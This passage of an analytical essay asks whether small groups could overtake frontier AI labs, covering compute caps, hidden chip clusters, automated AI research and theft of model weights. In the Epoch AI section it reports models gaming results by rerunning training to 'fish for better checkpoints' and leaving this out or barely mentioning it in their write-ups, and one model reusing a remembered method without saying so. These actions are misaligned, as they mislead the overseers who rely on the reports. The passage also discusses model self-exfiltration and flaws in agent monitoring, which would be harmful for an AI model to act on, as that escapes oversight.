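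This would slow small groups as well, because they depend on discoveries made elsewhere. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, cutting the share of computing that goes to capabilities from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of progress. If the same happened across the field, a would fall from 4 to about 2, and the $5 million team would wait 3.2 years instead of 2.0. The slowdown could be greater, because the limit would also restrict the use of AI agents as researchers.

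Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI accelerates out of control, by about a year. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any of the details. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

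### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and three others, describes one such agreement. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies catch up with the frontier in the meantime. The scenario is a recommendation, and its creators say they don't expect it to happen.

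In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes a plan to make all AI research public. Anybody could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. The trained parameters would remain secure, even from the researchers. Outsiders, including experts at rival companies, could then spot a dangerous practice and check whether a company had stopped it. Cotra likes the idea but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

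Publishing everything removes the protection that secrecy gives the leaders, so the plan depends on controlling chips. A hidden project could read about every new algorithm but would have few chips to run it on.

Even a small share of the world's AI chips could matter if governments failed to find it. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic imply that the world had at least 8.5 million H100s' worth of AI computing at the end of 2025. One percent of that is 85,000, about three times what a 100-day run of 10^26 operations requires. Chips scattered among many owners would be far less useful than a single cluster. How much the missed chips matter depends heavily on how much computation a dangerous model needs.

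That was the issue in the December 2026 dispute over Anthropic's disclosure, which backslashN had called bad news for agreements of this kind. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, inferred from the disclosure that frontier models need less computation than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. The commenter concluded that hidden projects are easier than the planners assumed, so the pause can't last as long.

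Nesov replied that the news is bad only if the more dangerous capabilities need equally little compute. He supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered later cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

A simple calculation shows how much each lesson matters. Suppose a hidden project can't get any new chips, and a dangerous model would take K times as much computation as the largest run it can do. The project can close that gap only with better algorithms. If these cut the computation needed by a factor of a each year, it reaches the dangerous level after ln(K) ÷ ln(a) years. In the table, K starts at 100, an illustrative value, and is then divided by three to show what happens if the planners overestimated the computation needed by that factor.

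| Yearly progress in algorithms | K = 100 | K = 33 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.3 | 17.6 years | 13.4 years |
| a = 2 | 6.6 years | 5.1 years |
| a = 4 | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |

If the computation needed is a third of what was assumed, the pause is about a quarter shorter. Doubling a from 2 to 4 halves it. If the disclosure means that algorithms improve faster than people thought, that would therefore harm the plan more than the low number of operations. The disclosure is weaker evidence of faster improvement, though, because it gives the amount of computation the models took, not how quickly that amount is falling.

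The scenario's eleven years would require algorithms to improve very slowly. With a K of 100, a could be no higher than about 1.5, and even with a K of 10,000, it would have to stay below 2.3. Under Plan A, regulators would try to slow this progress by steering companies towards gains from larger training runs, and towards advances that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of reinforcement learning tasks or algorithms that work well only at large scale. Such advances would help a small hidden cluster much less than the large monitored ones. But the plan would fail if Byrnes is right that a very different kind of algorithm could produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware, because researchers would be free to publish it unless regulators had already banned that line of work.

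Relying on larger training runs creates its own danger. A list of suggested further work on *Plan A* includes Davidson's objection that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that companies are not allowed to use for the most dangerous research but could quickly redirect to it if the agreement collapsed. One alternative on the list is to limit the supply of computing instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. But a hidden cluster of any given size would then be larger relative to the legal ones, so a secret project that posed little threat under the original plan might gain a real lead.

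## Judging whether a small group could overtake the leaders

In the calculations so far, the $5 million team stays behind the leaders. Waiting for cheaper chips would not be enough to put it ahead. It might get ahead by making a discovery that nobody else has made, using AI to do research faster than the leaders can, or stealing one of their models.

### A private discovery

In the original running example, the leaders can spend 28 times as much on a training run as the team. A new method that needed only 1/28 of the computation would cancel that advantage, unless the leaders had it too. If the field's algorithms improve sixfold a year, a 28-fold saving equals ln(28) ÷ ln(6), or 1.9 years of progress. At threefold a year, it equals three years.

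At the late-2026 price, the team needs a 38-fold saving just to draw level with the leaders. At the central growth rates, each year of lead multiplies the required saving by about 15. The table includes Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years for the lead that a takeover might require.

| Lead over the leaders | Saving the discovery must provide |
|---|---|
| None | 38-fold |
| 0.3 years | 85-fold |
| 1 year | 570-fold |
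| 3 years | 126,000-fold |

If the team took a year to turn its discovery into a finished model, the leaders' spending would grow 2.5-fold in that time, so the team would need a 95-fold saving just to match them.

The Transformer is the only major advance in language models that is clearly in this range, with a saving of at least 20-fold in large runs. Chinchilla's correction and mixture-of-experts designs saved much less.

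The Transformer's origin is fairly encouraging for small groups. The 2017 paper that introduced it had eight authors, who trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days. Renting eight H100s for that long would now cost about $1,800. So Josephson's argument that the most valuable algorithms take the most computation to find has at least one large exception. Chinchilla fits the argument better, since DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out the correction.

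However, those eight people worked mainly at Google, and they published their method. A small team might also have failed to recognize the Transformer's value, because its advantage is much smaller in small experiments. The team would have had to commit its one big training run without knowing whether that advantage would grow with scale.

Many small improvements can also add up to a large one, as they did in the public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly. But most of that speed-up came from work that was already public, which the leaders could also use.

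Anthropic's research computing probably costs about $12 billion a year, 2,400 times the team's whole budget. If the chance of a great discovery were proportional to spending, a thousand such teams together would be less than half as likely as Anthropic to make one. That probably underestimates them, because a thousand independent teams would try stranger ideas than one company would, and only one has to succeed. Byrnes' brain-like algorithm is the kind of idea that could be worth far more than 38-fold. The chance that some small group finds such an idea is much higher than the chance that any particular group does.

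The winning team would then have to keep its method secret, which could be hard, since rivals produced their own reasoning models within months of o1. If the leaders rediscovered the method after six months, they could use it in a training run 38 times larger. The team would have spent 100 days of those six months on its own training run, leaving less than three months to exploit its lead.

This route would look much more likely if a small laboratory matched the frontier on private tests, using a training run whose size outsiders could verify. It would also look much more likely if a small team's method produced tenfold savings in cheap experiments and continued to do so when a large developer adopted it. It would look less likely if leaders regularly turned out to have had such methods already, or if large-scale ablation experiments traced recent progress to expensive data and reinforcement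 learning tasks.

### Whether AI research can feed on itself

A small group might not need a brilliant idea of its own if AI could do the research. Davidson and others at Forethought have studied whether automating research could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms lead to AI systems that are better at finding further algorithmic improvements, without any additional chips.

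In many models of this process, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If research inputs double each year and efficiency quadruples, r is 2. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do about twice as much research, so each improvement provides some of the research needed for the next. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes six months, the pace when a is 4.

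| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |
| 1 | The same length | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | More than 500 years |

Small errors in r matter most when r is close to 1. In Davidson's invented example, removing the effect of larger training runs lowered the yearly efficiency gain from 3 to 2.5, which would cut r by about a sixth. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.25 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.1 would fall to 0.92, which implies that progress would gradually slow down.

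Even if an explosion needs no additional hardware, a small group would normally start one later than the leaders, because the leaders would have AI capable of the research first. If r is 2 and the group gets such AI two years after a leader, the leader will have finished its thousandfold gain four months before the group starts.

The team could start sooner by renting or downloading a capable model, but it would have far fewer chips to run it on. Its $5 million would rent about 210 H100s for a year. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 8,000 times as many. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

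Chips also limit how many ideas researchers can test. Suppose the team had as much research labour as OpenAI but only 1/8,000 of the computing power for experiments. By Tadepalli's formula for software progress, its own research would still advance 57 times more slowly. The slowdown may be even greater, because the formula assumes that extra labour can make up for missing experiments without limit, while even a brilliant researcher may have to wait until a decisive experiment can be run.

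### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about AI's contribution to research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to interview about fifteen Anthropic employees and review internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It then compared how fast Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose afterwards.

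| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The result is lower with all developers included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

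METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, though other factors probably helped in late 2025. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after counting the growth in compute for experiments. That estimate is compatible with METR's point because experiments are a separate expense from training, but it suggests that much of the acceleration depends on money that small groups don't have.

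Researchers' work must speed up more than capabilities do, for reasons Cotra (2026) gives in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities also depend on training compute, which isn't growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments keeps growing as before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 today.

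Anthropic's staff informally report that their output has risen about 12-fold, but other evidence supports only a lower minimum. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. By Tadepalli's formula, multiplying labour by 2 to 12 would by itself make algorithms improve 1.5 to 4 times as fast.

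How much this helps the $5 million team depends mainly on whether the leaders' discoveries spread. If all the leaders matched Anthropic's pace, they would make 24 months of progress each year, measured at the old rate. With the central values, the team would make about 20 months of progress a year if it received every new algorithm immediately, but only eight if it received none of the extra discoveries. It would fall further behind in both cases, but much faster in the second.

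Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redaction makes it harder to judge whether a small group could overtake the leaders, because a shortage of computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that would most clearly protect the leaders' advantage.

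In the assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

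### Epoch AI's test of an AI researcher

A small group with few human experts would need AI that can take a project from idea to result. Epoch AI tested this ability by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new late-stage training method that would beat a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

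Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI credited it with 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A team relying on either model would have needed an expert to notice this.

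Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. So implementing the idea is difficult, as well as having it, since these models struggled with a method they already knew.

This is a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models of a year ago would have. The result is still useful evidence about small groups because the test was so cheap. If the chips were H100s, 3,000 hours would cost about $8,200 at the late-2026 price, and the $5 million team could pay for 600 attempts, though at present most of them would produce misleading reports.

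The results from METR and Epoch AI are consistent if AI currently makes good researchers much faster but can't replace them. Then the leaders benefit most, because they employ the most good researchers. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, a team of 10 does the work of 100, but a company with 1,000 researchers does the work of 10,000. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies creativity and judgment as the main things agents lack, and suggests that limited computing power could slow progress even after agents acquire both.

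AI may soon do most of the research at the leading companies. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is only an extrapolation, but a $5 million team that copies known methods can't start training the equivalent of a late-2026 model until 2029 at the earliest, a year or more after Claude might be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research.

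A small group's chances would look better if there were evidence that AI can make large discoveries with very few experiments. For example, a model might match the human method in a test like Epoch AI's, then repeat the success on many unfamiliar problems for a few thousand dollars each. Davidson's proposed measurements of algorithmic progress at constant training compute would show whether r is well above 1, but a high r alone would mostly favor whoever started first. Anthropic now publishes figures on its computing and on how much of its AI research is done by AI. If progress speeds up only when research computing also grows, small groups have little hope of overtaking the leaders by this route.

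### A stolen model

Stealing a model doesn't require any research ability. A model's parameters are a large file, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would be 1.4 terabytes, which would take about four hours to transfer at 100 megabytes a second.

The thief would then be level with the victim, and ahead of everyone else if the model was unreleased. But the stolen model wouldn't improve by itself, and a year later the leader would have a better one. In the central case, theft gives the $5 million team a capability about two or three years before it could have trained a model with that capability itself.

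The team could train the stolen model further, but its $5 million would buy less than 3% of the computation in a 10^26-operation run. It would also have few chips to run the model on. If it had $2 million left after paying staff, it could rent about 83 H100s for a year, enough to run three copies of a model that needs 24 H100s per copy. Each copy could handle many requests at once, but the leader could run tens of thousands of copies at one large site. A model that copied itself out of a company's data centre would face the same shortage of chips, unless it could earn money or take over other people's computers.

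A state could make much better use of a stolen model. With $10 billion and enough chips, it could add far more training than the model received in its original run, and might overtake the victim. If it also stole the training code and research notes, it wouldn't have to rediscover the leader's methods. The small team would benefit from those too, but it would still have 38 times less money for its next run.

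Theft could help a small group much more if the group also made a discovery. At the central growth rates, the leaders' effective compute doubles about every three months. If the group started from a stolen copy of their latest model, it could get three months ahead with an improvement equivalent to only doubling training compute. Without the stolen copy, it would need an 85-fold saving in compute for a similar lead. The improvement would have to work on a finished model and need little compute to apply. Some gains from reinforcement learning might qualify.

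A confirmed theft of a frontier model's parameters would be the clearest sign that this route is open. Weak internal monitoring is a less direct sign, because the thief might be an employee or an AI agent already inside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

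Strictly limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model would make theft less likely. At one megabyte a second, copying the 1.4-terabyte file would take 16 days, which would give the company much longer to notice.
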